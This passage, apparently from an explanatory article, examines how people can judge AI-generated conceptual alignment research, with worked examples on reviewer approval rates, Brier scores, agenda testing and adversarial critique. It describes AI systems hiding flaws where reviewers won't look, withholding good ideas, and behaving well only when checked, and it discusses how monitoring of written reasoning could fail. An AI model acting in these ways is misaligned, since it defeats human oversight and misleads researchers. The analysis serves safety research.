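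Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are good, and a reviewer approves 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones.

| | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Share of approved proposals that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest proposer | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| Proposer who hides flaws where the reviewer won't look | 16 | 64 | 20% |

In the second case, 80% of the bad proposals pass, the same rate as the good ones. The approved proposals are then no better on average than the original 100, even though the reviewer is still just as good at finding honest mistakes.

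A proposer can cause the same problem without meaning to deceive anyone, as a model trained to please a judge may do.

Leike accepts that deliberately misleading work may be much harder to judge, and recommends discarding any AI research that people can't evaluate rigorously. This is a sensible precaution, but it would also discard good conceptual work. It also wouldn't help if an AI system capable of excellent research chose to withhold its ideas, because reviewers who saw only its submissions couldn't tell.

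Judges therefore need evidence about the proposer too. Carlsmith suggests studying how an AI's behaviour carries over from tasks that people can check to harder ones. For example, researchers could train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones whose answers they know. Success would give them some reason to trust it on problems they can't solve themselves. But this test doesn't work for a system that behaves well only when it expects people to check.

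### Partial remedies

**Testing parts of the agenda.** A laboratory can break an agenda into claims and test some of them soon. The monitoring agenda might depend on four claims:

1. Today's models reveal dangerous plans in their written reasoning.
2. Monitoring software can recognize those plans.
3. Both of these remain true for somewhat larger models.
4. Future models will still write readable reasoning that reflects what they do.

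Researchers could test the first three claims within months. If each of these has an 80% chance of being true, the fourth has a 50% chance, and the four are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.8³ × 0.5, or about 26%. If the first three pass their tests, that chance rises to 50%. More tests of the same three claims can't raise it above 50%. Early tests are still worthwhile because if one claim fails, researchers could avoid years of work.

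Breaking up a problem helps only if the judges can understand the pieces. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics, no matter how small the pieces were.

**Scoring past forecasts.** Judges can write down probabilities for events that will soon happen or not. A common measure, the Brier score, is

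(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A judge who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. For AI judges, Carlsmith suggests using events that happened after their training data ended, which allows researchers to score them immediately.

A laboratory would need about 35 yes-or-no forecasts to have a good chance of distinguishing a judge who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time. That is manageable for events a few months away, but not for events ten years away. Also, a judge who predicts next quarter's experiments well may be poor at predicting how a new kind of AI system will behave.

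**Adversarial critique.** A laboratory can have people or AI systems look for flaws in a proposal, or have two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Leike reports that AI critiques helped people find 50% more flaws in one experiment, though the task was not hard for people. Carlsmith proposes a more relevant test in which researchers plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and check whether AI assistance helps people who missed the errors to find them.

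Critics will miss errors that they share with the proposer. A reader of Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) argues that science corrects itself partly because independent groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model propose, carry out and criticize the research, they may all make the same mistakes. A reader of Wentworth's post notes that alignment researchers have debated one another for years and still disagree, so more debaters may not produce agreement.

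Leike suggests another remedy for weak research taste, which is to let models try many ideas, keep the interesting findings and replicate them many times. Replication guards against lucky results, but it can't show that a finding matters for a future system.

### How much important research is like this?

Carlsmith reports that some people think conceptual work is almost the only alignment research that matters, while others think it is nearly irrelevant. Carlsmith himself expects that people will need conceptual research to safely build AI systems far more capable than humans, and he repeats in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that success may require a lot of it. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can rely mainly on experiments to build an AI researcher as good as the best human experts. They could then use that AI researcher to improve their methods for judging conceptual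 work.

Leike, who now works at Anthropic, thinks researchers can make much of the field measurable. For example, they can score weak-to-strong supervision by how much of the performance gap it recovers, or use AI auditors to test how often a model misbehaves. He admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear answers, despite working on them for much of the year. But decisions that require taste take up very little of his team's research time, so he expects large gains from automating the rest.

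The share of time a task takes is a poor guide to its importance, because an hour spent choosing a direction can determine what a team does for a year. Measurable goals can also mislead. For example, some of the success of Wen and colleagues' agents did not carry over to new tasks. Baig and colleagues, citing Bowkis and colleagues (2026), say that many questions in AI safety have no clear measure of progress.

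Outside AI safety, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Cooper and colleagues cite similar evidence from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that AI agents had significantly worse judgement than human experts but were exceptionally strong where they could try many approaches and check progress easily. The rising scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index are consistent with this, because models can improve at both kinds of task while the gap in performance grows.

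Researchers could test how well people judge conceptual research by collecting theoretical claims about AI from ten years ago that experiments have since confirmed or refuted, and comparing the results with what experts thought at the time. They could also ask a model trained only on text from before the experiments to judge the same claims, although Carlsmith notes that training one specially would be expensive. The sample would leave out claims that nobody can test yet, which may be the hardest to judge.
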